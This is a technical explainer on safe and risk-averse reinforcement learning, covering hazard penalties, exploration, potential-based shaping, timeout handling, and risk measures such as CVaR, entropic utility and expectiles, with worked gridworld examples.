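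A later version, the poster *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), gives upper and lower bounds on the Minmax penalty instead of an exact formula. It states that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. The 2026 version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), focuses on a rule of thumb in which the agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference between them as the penalty.

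The rule has the advantage of adjusting the penalty to the scale of the task. On Frozen Lake, accurate estimates would give a penalty of about 1, which is low enough for the agent to head for the goal. However, the 2023 version of the algorithm keeps the most extreme values from the whole of training, so a single bad estimate early on can raise the penalty permanently. On a map like this one, with a threshold at 4.67, that could be enough to stop the agent from heading for the goal. A tester who uses the rule should log the penalty along with the results.

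### The price of a penalty that is too large

If the agent can avoid the hazard completely, the penalty can in theory be arbitrarily large, but learning time limits it in practice. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties between 0 and 5 in a grid with one lava square, where the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, lost 0.1 per step and had its action replaced by a random one 25% of the time. They used Q-learning with ε = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, for 10,000 episodes in each of 70 runs. Small penalties led to policies that ended in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. The penalty their algorithm found gave a good balance between safety and learning speed.

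The penalty also rose with the amount of slip, as the theory predicts. The failure rate rose too, despite the larger penalty, because the agent starts next to the lava and a slip can carry it straight in.

Large penalties slow learning, probably because the agent's value estimates take longer to recover from an accident. With a step size of 0.1, an accidental fall with a 5-point penalty lowers the estimate for the action by about 0.5, even if the action is usually a good one. The estimate returns to within 0.1 of its old value after 16 visits that go well. A 100-point penalty lowers the estimate by about 10, and recovery takes 44 such visits. Until the estimate recovers, the agent avoids the action, so those visits happen only through exploration.

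Thomas and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulated robots. Their algorithm learns a model of the robot's dynamics and practices on ten-step runs predicted by that model, so most of its mistakes happen in those runs. It calculates the penalty from the formula above, using the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. When they fixed the penalty by hand instead, larger values led to substantially fewer falls during training but slower progress on the task.

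The loss of reward can also persist after training. In a version of Safety Gym's navigation task where touching a hazard ended the episode, Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared an agent that used their learned penalty with three standard methods, two of which had a cost limit of 0. Their agent failed far less often but also earned a lower return, which they attribute to the task's reward for moving towards the goal, since it favors direct routes. They acknowledge that their method treats all hazards as equally bad, which can make an agent overcautious around minor ones.

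Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough, even though their theorem allows any larger one. In a small grid, the tester can find it by solving for the best policy at many penalties and noting where the policy changes. In a larger environment, the tester can instead train with several penalties, each perhaps three times the last, and report task success, failures and timeouts for each. If the results hardly change over a wide range, they probably don't depend on a lucky choice of penalty.

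## Learning from sparse or negative rewards

With the right penalty, the policy that earns the most reward is a good one, but the agent still has to find it. Two sets of rewards can have the same best policy but differ greatly in how long an agent takes to find it and how many accidents it has on the way.

### Waiting for the first success

On the standard 4 by 4 map of Frozen Lake, an agent that picks every action at random reaches the goal in 1.39% of episodes. Slipping does not change this figure, because a random agent is equally likely to move in each of the four directions either way.

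A Q-learning agent whose table starts at zero learns nothing until it first reaches the goal. Every step before that gives a reward of 0 and leads to a cell whose estimates are all 0, so the update doesn't change the table. Falling into a hole also gives 0, so the agent doesn't learn from falls either. About a quarter of such agents will still have a table of zeros after 100 episodes. The first success changes only the entry for the last action before the goal, and later visits spread its value back towards the start one step at a time.

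The figure of one in 72 assumes that the agent breaks ties at random. Code often breaks them by taking the first action on the list instead. In Frozen Lake the first action is "left", so an agent with a blank table chooses "left" everywhere. On the slippery map it slides up and down the first column until it falls into the hole at the bottom, and without slip it pushes against the edge until time runs out. If it never explores, it can't reach the goal in either version. With ε = 0.1 on the slippery map, it reaches the goal about once in 11,000 episodes, so this rule makes the first reward about 150 times rarer than random tie-breaking does.

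In the official tutorial, Pierré breaks ties at random and leaves a cell blank in the plot of the learned policy if the agent has learned nothing there, since the cell would otherwise show an arrow pointing left. On maps without slip, the tutorial's agent needed about 300 episodes to learn a 7 by 7 map, 800 for 9 by 9 and 1,800 for 11 by 11. It had more trouble when holes covered more than about a tenth of the map. If an agent never solves a lake, checking whether it ever received a reward is useful before attributing the failure to its attitude to risk.

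### When a small cost points the wrong way

Frozen Lake is small enough that an agent acting at random will eventually reach the goal. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a task called Deep Sea, in which random actions are very unlikely to find the reward. The agent starts in the top-left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns. Each step takes it down a row and either left or right. A chest lies in the bottom-right corner, and the agent opens it only by choosing "right" N times in a row. Each move right subtracts 0.01/N from the agent's reward, while moving left carries no penalty. If the chest contains treasure worth 1, the best policy earns 0.99.

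Random play succeeds with probability (1/2)^N, so it needs 2^N episodes on average. That is about 1,000 for N = 10 and more than a quadrillion for N = 50.

In Deep Sea, the penalties for moving right add up to only 1% of the treasure and don't change the best policy. But they make learning harder, because once the agent has tried both directions in a cell, "left" looks better. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 then goes right only 5% of the time. It makes five such moves in a row about once in 3.2 million attempts, compared with once in 32 for random play. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 collection of small diagnostic tasks, includes Deep Sea for this reason and counts a run as a success only if the agent learns in fewer than the 2^N episodes expected of random search.

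In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), a standard learning method couldn't solve grids deeper than about 14 within 100,000 episodes. The paper's method, which makes the agent seek out what it is unsure about, solved a grid of depth 250 in 99 of 100 runs of a million episodes each. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) uses a harsher version of the task, in which moving left also earns a small reward, at depths of up to 40.

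But an agent can explore efficiently without exploring safely. In Osband and colleagues' version, the chest is as likely to hold a bomb worth −1 as treasure, and the agent can find out only by opening it. An optimistic agent, which assumes treasure until it learns otherwise, finds out within N episodes, but half the time it does so by setting off the bomb.

The effect of a small penalty also appears in neural networks. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to find an invisible path, where a step off the path sends the agent back. When only success was rewarded, five networks with memory reached average success rates of 14% to 20%. Adding a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path did not change the best policy, since an agent that knows the path never incurs it. But the agents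 learned to stay put, and success fell to zero in all five networks and in a sixth without memory. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states raised success from zero to between 13% and 59% in the five networks with memory.

If stepping off the path counted as a violation, the agents that stayed put would have scored very well on safety. Robots can fail in the same way. When *Trajectory First* (2025) raised the collision penalties in a button-pressing task, one existing method produced policies that never touched the button.

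### Starting values

Zero is a neutral starting value only if the true values are close to zero. In Cliff Walking, every step gives a reward of −1 or worse, so every action's true value is negative and starting the table at zero is optimistic. When the agent tries an action, its estimated value drops below those of the untried actions, so the agent has tried all four actions in a cell by its fourth visit, even with ε = 0.

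This explores thoroughly with no extra effort, but one of the actions in the cells above the cliff is "down", so the agent falls at least once from each of those cells that it visits four times. The start is also next to the cliff, so an agent that begins with a blank table and trains for more than a few episodes will certainly fall at least once. It can't pass a test that allows no falls during learning, however small its exploration rate.

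Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, give a general rule for the first update. If every estimate starts at Q₀, the target for an ordinary step is R + γQ₀. The estimate rises if this is more than Q₀, which means that

R > (1 − γ)Q₀

The agent comes to prefer an action when its estimate rises and to prefer the others when it falls. The table shows this for Frozen Lake, using the tutorial's step size of 0.8 and discount factor of 0.95.

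| Starting value | Estimate after a step on ice | Estimate after a fall | What a greedy agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.20 | Tries other actions, and leaves the one that led to the hole until last |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Depends on how the code breaks ties |
| −1 | −0.96 | −0.20 | Repeats what it tried first, and prefers the hole to anything else |

The bottom row shows that low starting values can fail to make an agent cautious. The agent expects −1 from every action and gets 0 from the hole, so falling looks like its best option so far. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, also notes that a learner may need exponential time to find a goal if its starting values are below the true ones. Optimistic values reduce this to polynomial time in environments without randomness.

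The figures after a fall include no estimate of future reward. The tutorial's code always adds the discounted estimate for the next cell, but after a fall this adds zero because the entries for holes and the goal start at zero and never change. A tester who starts the whole table at 1 must set those entries back to zero, or the first fall will give the same estimate as a step on ice.

Unlike optimism, a penalty for falling can discourage exploration. If falling into a hole gives a reward of −1 and the table starts at zero, a single slip leaves a negative estimate for an action that leads towards the goal, while actions that have never led to a fall stay at 0. The agent then won't explore beyond the hole unless a random move takes it that way again.

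A penalty on every step lets the agent return to an action that went badly early on. In slippery Cliff Walking, one early fall with a step size of 0.1 lowers an action's estimated value to about −10, but the penalty also lowers the estimates of the alternatives each time the agent uses them, so it eventually tries the first action again. In a harder version of MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) found that exploration was no longer the bottleneck when every step gave a reward of −1.

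### Subtracting a constant from every reward

A tester can create this optimism by subtracting the same amount from every reward. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han et al., 2022) shows that this is equivalent to changing the starting values. If the task never ends, adding b to every reward raises every value by b/(1 − γ), so a learner that starts at zero with the new rewards behaves like one that starts at −b/(1 − γ) with the old ones. With γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.5 from every reward is like starting at 50, which is very optimistic when the goal is worth 1.

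Sun and colleagues tested this with DQN, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, on MountainCar and four MiniGrid navigation tasks, with ten runs for each method. Subtracting 0.5 from the rewards improved exploration. Adding a popular bonus for visiting unfamiliar states made DQN perform worse than it did with no bonus. They suggest this happened because the bonus starts out positive everywhere, so it acts like pessimistic starting values. The bonus helped when they subtracted a constant from it so that it was never positive.

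Raising the rewards can also help agents that learn only from recorded data, since they can't check an optimistic guess by trying it. In these tests, a positive shift improved the results and a negative shift worsened them.

This equivalence fails when episodes end at different times, and adding a constant to every reward can then change the best policy, as Müller and Kudenko point out. If a hazard ends the episode, a negative shift gives the agent a reason to fail. For example, if a tester subtracts 0.5 from every reward on the small slippery lake, the careful route averages about −24 without discounting, while jumping into the nearest hole averages about −3. A positive shift rewards the agent for surviving and can keep it from finishing. In the maze that Sun and colleagues use as their opening example, the agent only has to find a goal, so a negative shift just favors getting there quickly.

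### Shaping rewards with a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to guide a learner without changing the best policy. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In tasks with episodes, the potential has to be 0 in every state that ends one.

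For example, a corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with γ = 0.9. Cell 0 is a hazard and cell 4 is the goal, and both end the episode. One possible potential is the distance from the hazard, which is 1, 2 and 3 in cells 1 to 3. Another is minus the distance to the goal, which is −3, −2 and −1 in the same cells.

| Move | F, using distance from the hazard | F, using minus the distance to the goal |
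|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 to the hazard | −1.0 | +3.0 |
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Cell 2 to cell 1 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| Cell 3 to cell 2 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Cell 3 to the goal | −3.0 | +1.0 |

With the first potential, an agent that walks from cell 2 to the goal collects 0.7 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2 in shaping rewards. If it walks into the hazard instead, it collects −1.1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −2. Detours don't change the total, because each cell's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves. Only the potential of the starting cell remains, so every finished episode from cell 2 has a shaping total of −Φ(2), and the policies keep their ranking. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other form of bonus can guarantee this without further assumptions about the environment.

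An arbitrary bonus does not cancel in this way. Suppose the goal is worth 1, and the designer adds 0.5 for each step towards it and nothing for a step back. Walking from cell 2 to the goal then earns 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85. Stepping back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever earns 0.5/(1 − 0.81) = 2.63, so the best policy never reaches the goal. In a well-known early case, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal rode in circles to collect its bonus for progress.

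Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping is another way of setting the initial Q-values. Given the same experience, a Q-learning agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose Q-values start higher by the potential Φ(s). The potential is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't change which action ranks highest, and the two agents behave identically if both are epsilon-greedy. The result also holds for SARSA.

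### What shaping does near a hazard

The guarantee applies only to the best policy and doesn't rule out accidents during learning. In cell 1 of the corridor, the potential based on the goal gives a shaping reward of 3 for stepping into the hazard and 1.2 for stepping away. Stepping away is better in the long run, because later shaping rewards make up the difference and the agent also gets the reward for the goal. Early in training, the agent hasn't learned this, so stepping into the hazard looks better. The other potential discourages stepping into the hazard from the start, but it also subtracts 3 for reaching the goal, whose own reward is only 1.

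Müller and Kudenko show that this dilemma is general. Adding a constant to the potential can correct the signals for ordinary steps, but it may make all the ways an episode can end look good at first, or all of them look bad. Leaving the constant out can slow learning. On a grid where only reaching the goal was rewarded, their agents learned the best policy within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched the starting values.

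Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured the effect on deaths. They trained agents in 9-by-9 MiniGrid rooms, where the agents saw only a small area around them. One room contained a line of lava with a single opening. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest path around the lava.

The straight-line potential gives an agent about halfway to the goal a reward of about 0.5 for stepping into lava and 0.12 for the best step forward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted more deaths early in training, and this potential more than doubled early deaths without detectably speeding up learning. The straight line can also lead across the lava, which may account for some of the deaths. The shortest-path potential sped up learning, but calculating it requires a map of the room. A third scheme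 rewarded progress without penalizing retreat, and all 20 runs with it failed to learn the task.

Shaping can also make a learner too cautious. *RECREG* (2026) tested potential-based shaping in tasks with a safety rule, and one learner collapsed to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged by design, so it can't make that policy keep a greater distance from a hazard. A designer who wants a safety margin has to change the task. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) does this explicitly, adding a cost that isn't potential-based and begins some way outside each obstacle. The cost is meant to replace a best policy that skims the obstacles with one that stays clear of them.

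### A timeout is not a failure

When a fall ends an episode, no more rewards can follow, so the update target is just the last reward. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* explains that when a time limit ends the episode, the target should also include the discounted value of the final state, because the agent could have continued. Code that omits this term treats the final state's value as 0 at every timeout.

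For a robot that earns rewards by staying upright, this makes a timeout look like a fall. Suppose it earns 1 per step and γ = 0.99, so that staying up forever is worth 100. If the robot can't tell how much time is left, and the limit is T steps, the faulty update settles at a value v that satisfies

v = 1 + 0.99 × (1 − 1/T) × v

With a limit of 1,000 steps, v is about 91, and with a limit of 200 steps, it is about 67. The agent undervalues staying upright, so it underestimates how much reward it loses by falling.

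With negative rewards, the error makes values too high instead of too low. If Cliff Walking had a time limit, the last action before a timeout would seem to be worth −1, better than nearly everything else on the grid, and the agent might learn to go back there and wait. Müller and Kudenko saw something similar when every step gave −1. They set the potential to zero at the time limit, which turned large negative potentials into large rewards for timing out, and in some runs the agent kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had stopped. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate the potential at the time limit as usual, which suits code that keeps the next state's value. Setting it to zero suits code that treats a timeout as an ending.

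The error used to be widespread. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, the developers of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, checked the top four web search results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 and found that only one handled timeouts correctly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the distinction the most consequential implementation detail. A safety report should state which rule the code follows, as *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does in its appendix.

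In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained the one-legged robot Hopper in short episodes of 200 or 300 steps (the paper gives both figures). With the correction, it learned to hop for at least a million steps and clearly outperformed the standard version.

When a time limit is part of the task, as when a robot has a fixed time to cover as much ground as possible, Pardo and colleagues recommend showing the agent how much time is left and treating the timeout as a true ending. The agent may then take more risks towards the end. In one example, a car can stay in a queue, with a 50% chance of moving up a place at each step, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a collision. An agent that is given the remaining time learns to adjust its choice to it. In Hopper, the agent learned to throw itself forward just before the end,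 which gained distance and left no time for the fall to count against it. The same policy would be a poor choice for a robot that has to keep moving after the time limit.

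## Choosing and testing a risk-averse objective

Penalties, shaping and starting values affect what an agent learns and how quickly, but the agent still maximizes its average return. To make it accept a lower average return for protection against very low returns, the designer has to change the objective. Several risk-averse objectives are in common use, and they can rank the same two routes differently.

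Suppose an agent has to get past a cliff. Route A runs along the edge and returns −13 in 99% of episodes. In the other 1%, a gust blows the agent over after seven steps, which ends the episode with a return of −107. Route B is a detour that always returns −17. Route A averages −13.94, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. An agent that takes Route B gives up about 3 points per episode on average to avoid a 1% chance of falling.

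### Four ways to score a risky route

The simplest change is to subtract a penalty for variance from the average of the return R:

score = average(R) − β × variance(R)

Route A's variance is about 87.5, so the agent prefers B once β is above 0.035. But a variance penalty applies to unusually high returns as well as low ones. A route C that returned −17 in 90% of episodes and −7 in the rest would never do worse than B, but its variance would be 9, so an agent with β above 0.11 would choose B.

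The entropic objective, also called exponential utility, gives bad returns more weight by putting them in an exponent:

score = −(1/λ) × ln(average of e^(−λR))

The coefficient λ is positive for a risk-averse agent, though Jonnalagadda and colleagues use the opposite sign. Route A scores −14.55 at λ = 0.01 and −27.7 at λ = 0.05, and the better route changes from A to B at about λ = 0.027. For small λ, the score is close to the average minus λ/2 times the variance, but this approximation can be badly wrong when the danger is a rare disaster. At λ = 0.05, it gives route A about −16.1, which incorrectly ranks A above B.

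The entropic objective takes every return into account, but the right value of its coefficient, λ, depends on the scale of the rewards. A designer who multiplies all rewards by ten must divide λ by ten to keep the same preferences. Jonnalagadda and colleagues first run a risk-neutral policy and scale the coefficient by the policy's average return divided by the variance of its returns. The designer then picks a number between −1 and 1. This rule can't set a coefficient from a policy that gets the same return every time, because the variance is zero.

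CVaR averages the returns in the worst fraction α of episodes. For route A and α = 5%, these are the 1% that end in a fall and another 4% that return −13, so the average is (0.01 × (−107) + 0.04 × (−13)) / 0.05 = −31.8. The agent takes B at any α below 23.5%. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* gives a formula that is useful for calculation:

CVaR = maximum over y of [y − (1/α) × average of max(y − R, 0)]

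The best y is the α-quantile of the return, also called the value at risk. For route A the 5% quantile is −13, so the quantile alone does not show that the agent sometimes falls.

CVaR leaves out returns above the quantile. If 95% of route A's episodes returned +1,000 instead of −13, its CVaR at 5% would still be −31.8 and the agent would still take route B.

Tied returns can also cause errors. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) defines CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the quantile. This is correct when no two episodes have the same return, but grid worlds produce many identical returns. All of route A's returns are at or below its quantile of −13, so the definition gives their ordinary average, −13.94. Sorting the episodes and averaging exactly the worst 5% avoids this error, as does using the formula with y.

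Expectiles are less familiar. The ordinary average is the number y at which shortfalls below y and gains above it balance. An expectile at level α gives shortfalls more weight:

α × average of max(R − y, 0) = (1 − α) × average of max(y − R, 0)

The expectile at α = 0.5 is the average return, and at α = 0.05 a shortfall counts 19 times as much as an equal gain. Every episode affects an expectile, but α doesn't correspond to a share of episodes, so it is harder to explain to whoever has to accept the risk.

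| Objective | Setting | Score of route A | Agent prefers B (score −17) when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | None | −13.94 | Never |
| Variance penalty | β = 0.05 | −18.3 | β is above 0.035 |
| Entropic | λ = 0.01 | −14.55 | λ is above 0.027 |
| Entropic | λ = 0.05 | −27.7 | λ is above 0.027 |
| CVaR | α = 5% | −31.8 | α is below 23.5% |
| Expectile | α = 0.05 | −28.1 | α is below 0.185 |

### How an agent learns a risk measure

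Averages are easy to learn because each new result can nudge the estimate towards itself. Most risk measures need more than that.

One approach, a policy gradient for CVaR, works on whole episodes. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy, sorts them by return and keeps the worst fraction α. It then makes the actions in those episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each return is below the α-quantile. If the agent runs 400 episodes on route A with α = 5%, the worst 20 will include about four falls. The other 16 returned −13, which is the quantile itself, so they have no effect and the whole update comes from about four episodes.

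Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the distribution of returns for each action, for example as a list of quantiles, and updates it from the next reward and the distribution at the next state. The agent can then compute a risk measure from the distribution and choose the action that scores best. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* states that risk values computed this way are not guaranteed to be correct.

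In that paper, the agent instead learns a risk value for each action directly. For an expectile, it makes an ordinary update but takes a larger step when the outcome is worse than predicted than when it is better, 19 times as large at α = 0.05. CVaR requires two estimates per action, one updated quickly for the quantile and one updated more slowly for the average shortfall below it.

The entropic objective is difficult for a different reason. It takes the logarithm of an average, and this logarithm is biased when the average is estimated from samples. For a risk-averse agent, the bias makes risky routes look better than they are. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* studies two ways to address this bias. In one, the agent learns the exponential quantity directly, so it doesn't need the logarithm during learning. In the other, it first learns the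 average inside the logarithm, then uses it to update a second, slower estimate.

### When training discards the successes

Greenberg and colleagues show that training on only the worst 5% of episodes wastes the data from the other 95% and can stop learning altogether, a failure they call "blindness to success".

Their test is the Guarded Maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step subtracts 1, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes. When present, the guard imposes a random penalty that averages 32 points. Over all crossings the penalty averages 6.4 points, so the short path has the best average return. In the worst 5% of crossings it averages about 76 points, so an agent that maximizes CVaR at 5% should take the long path.

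A standard CVaR policy gradient failed to learn this. The agent sometimes took the long path in up to half of its episodes, but those episodes went well, so none was among the worst 5%. In most updates, the worst episodes had all reached neither the guard nor the target. They all had a return of −32, so none was below the quantile and the update was zero.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that this trap is very hard to escape. Suppose a share β of episodes is tied for the worst return, and β is larger than α. With N episodes per batch, the chance of escaping within n updates is at most n × e^(−2N(β − α)²). For α = 5%, β = 25% and batches of 400, the chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million. Larger batches don't help, and starting from a risk-neutral policy only encourages the short path.

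Frozen Lake with its default rewards is an extreme case. Even the best policy fails in at least 17.6% of episodes, and every failure returns 0, so CVaR at 5% is 0 for every policy and can't distinguish between them. With the 100-step limit, the CVaR level α must be above about 26% before any policy scores more than 0.

The proposed remedy, CeSoR, combines a schedule for α with a learned sampler. The agent starts out risk-neutral, and α shrinks gradually to its target over the first 80% of training, so that early updates include successful episodes. Meanwhile, the sampler learns which conditions lead to bad returns and makes them more frequent, for example by making the guard appear more often. Weighting the episodes corrects for this change. In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when the schedule and sampler were used together. It learned the short path with the schedule alone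 and got stuck with the sampler alone.

CeSoR also improved CVaR by 28% over the comparison methods in a driving task with α = 1%, where the agent follows an erratic car that occasionally brakes hard. The standard CVaR method did worse in this task than an agent that ignored risk, even on CVaR. In a server allocation task, the standard method kept eight servers running at all times, while CeSoR kept five and added more during peaks. However, CeSoR requires the designer to control the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often difficult elsewhere.

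The 2026 actor-critic method for expectiles and CVaR stores individual steps and learns from all of them, good and bad, without sorting episodes. It can do this because it applies the risk measure at every step, which is a different objective from applying it to the whole return.

### Why a plan can contradict itself

Suppose there is a gate before the cliff. It is open in 80% of episodes, and the agent walks through for a return of −5. In the other 20%, it is closed, and the agent must choose between routes A and B. The agent's objective is to maximize the 5% CVaR of the whole return.

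At the start, the agent should plan to take A if the gate is closed. The worst 5% of all episodes are the worst quarter of those with a closed gate, and in that quarter A averages −16.76, slightly better than B's −17. But if the agent finds the gate closed and then applies the same 5% rule to only the outcomes still possible, A scores −31.8 and B looks better. The agent then switches to B, even though its plan already accounted for a closed gate. If it always does this, its CVaR over all episodes worsens from −16.76 to −17, and its average return also falls.

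Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, state the condition that rules this out. In terms of returns, suppose two plans give the same reward now, and one of them will score at least as well as the other at the next step, whatever happens. It must then score at least as well today. CVaR of the whole return fails this test at the gate. Under a few mild conditions, a measure that passes has to be nested, with a one-step risk measure ρ applied again at every step:

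ρ(R₁ + γρ(R₂ + γρ(R₃ + …)))

A nested CVaR agent plans to take B and sticks to it. It is also much more pessimistic, because it takes the worst cases of the worst cases. At the gate, nested CVaR scores the route A plan at −31.8, although the worst 5% of episodes under that plan average −16.76. The 5% level in a nested objective is therefore a poor guide to the worst 5% of episodes, which a tester has to measure separately.

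The other solution is to keep the whole-return objective and remember the plan. The agent can fix y in the CVaR formula at the start, then minimize its average shortfall below y. With y = −13, the average shortfall is 0.94 on route A and 4 on route B, so the agent still takes A when it finds the gate closed. In longer tasks, it must also keep track of the rewards it has already received, which aren't part of a standard agent's observations.

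Without discounting, the entropic objective is consistent over time, because past rewards multiply every option's exponential by the same factor and don't affect the ranking. With a discount factor γ, the effective coefficient shrinks by a factor of γ at each step. Suppose γ = 0.99, the coefficient starts at 0.03, and the returns of A and B are measured from the moment of choice. An agent that faces the choice at the start takes B, but 15 steps later the coefficient is about 0.026 and the agent would take A. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* keeps the coefficient constant, which gives one fixed policy but can rank policies differently from the original objective.

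### Can a larger penalty do the same job?

A designer might prefer to adjust the rewards instead of the learning algorithm. This works for routes A and B, because if the penalty for a fall rises from 100 to just over 406, route A's average drops below −17 and a risk-neutral agent takes B.

But this only makes the agent avoid the harm the designer has penalized. Suppose the danger on route A is instead a long delay, so that 1% of episodes take 107 steps and none end in a fall. The returns are the same as before, so a CVaR agent at 5% still takes B. The larger penalty never applies, so the risk-neutral agent takes A.

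In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this limit for rewards that depend only on the current state and action, with a discount factor of at least 0.5. If two such reward functions rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order, their returns can differ only by a fixed scale and offset. No such reward function can therefore turn the original return into its exponential, its logarithm or a quadratic, which are the usual ways to express risk aversion in economics. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, but the reward for the current step can't depend on that total.

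The theorem is less restrictive than it sounds. Skalse and Abate require the new reward to rank all policies correctly, because an agent in a complex task will probably learn an imperfect policy. If the designer only needs one particular fixed, deterministic policy to be the best, some reward function will always make it so. The theorem also covers sequences that can't happen in a given environment. If the environment is a tree, where each state can be reached in only one way, the state determines the past and the reward can express any attitude to risk.

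A tester can get a similar effect in a small benchmark by adding the return so far to the state and giving the exponential score as a reward only at the end of the episode. But the agent then has to learn from a single reward per episode, which Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, consider a poor fit for most reinforcement learning methods.

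Skalse and Abate find the same kind of limit for instructions about what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start", which resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety. A designer who knows the environment can write a reward for such an instruction, but the same reward won't express it in every environment. Skalse and Abate also show that a constraint on a separate cost can't generally be incorporated into a single reward.

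### Four tests on the cliff

Every route on the standard cliff has a fixed return once exploration stops, so researchers who want to test risk aversion usually alter the grid. *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth, 2025) changed only the reward. Two of the 2026 studies added slips, and one left the grid unchanged.

| Study | Change to the grid | Objectives | Routes learned |
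|---|---|---|---|
| Pachal and colleagues, August 2025 | Extra penalty for distance from the goal during training | Average; Gini deviation | Far from the cliff for the average; along the edge for Gini deviation |
| *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, May 2026 | 20% chance of sliding into the cliff on sideways moves beside it; 10% chance of sliding down from part of the middle row | Expectile at 0.05; CVaR at 10% | Top row |
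| *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, August 2026 | Slips of 2% beside the cliff, 80% in the middle row and none in the top row; a fall gives −30 | Entropic at 0.0001 and 10 | Beside the cliff at 0.0001; farther away at 10 |
| Jonnalagadda and colleagues, November 2026 | None | Entropic at 0.01, 0 and −0.01; CVaR at 10% | Longest for the risk-averse entropic agent; no consistent pattern for CVaR |

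The May 2026 test comes closest to guaranteeing a trade-off in advance. An agent that walks along the edge makes ten sideways moves, each with a 20% chance of falling, so it falls in about 89% of attempts. That makes the edge a poor choice and leaves the middle and top rows. The middle route is shorter, and a slide from it leads only to the row below. Upward moves don't slide, so an agent that goes straight back up never falls. Without discounting, this route returns about −16 on average, while the top row always returns −17.

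The two routes therefore differ by about one point on average, and the risk-averse agent avoids only a delay of a few steps. All three risk-averse methods in the study learned to take the top row. This is good evidence that they respond to variable returns, but not that they reduce falls, since an agent that uses the middle row well doesn't fall either.

In the August 2026 grid, the route with the best average return depends on where slips lead, so a tester would have to solve the grid before calling either the cliffside route or the top-row route risk-neutral. If every slip beside the cliff led over the edge, an agent walking along it would fall in about 18% of attempts. If slips went equally often in each of the three unintended directions, it would fall in about 6.5%. The top row has no slips, but the agent has to cross the middle row twice to use it, and 80% of its moves there go wrong.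 The discount factor of 0.9 reduces the penalty for four extra steps to about 0.9 points.

The two coefficients in that study are also very far apart. In the windy example, route A scores −106.5 with λ = 10, almost its worst case, and −13.94 with λ = 0.0001, its average. The learned policies stayed farther from the cliff with the larger coefficient, as they should, but the experiment can't show whether the agents change routes at the right coefficient.

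In the August 2025 test, the special objective made agents take more risks. Distortion measures, which Pachal and colleagues study, replace the probability t of exceeding each return with a chosen function h(t). With h(t) = t², the score is the average return from the worse of two independent episodes. This score is mildly risk-averse, and route A gets −14.87. Ruszczyński and Zhang use a similar measure because it is easy to estimate from small samples. With the worst of five episodes, route A scores −17.6 and the agent switches to route B.

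Pachal and colleagues used h(t) = t − t², the Gini deviation, which is half the average difference between the returns of two episodes. It measures only spread, so route A scores 0.93 and route B scores 0. An agent that maximizes it favors variable returns. On the cliff, agents that maximized it averaged −13.6 and −14.1, with a worst episode of −123. The risk-neutral agents averaged −16.0 and −16.2 and never scored below −24.

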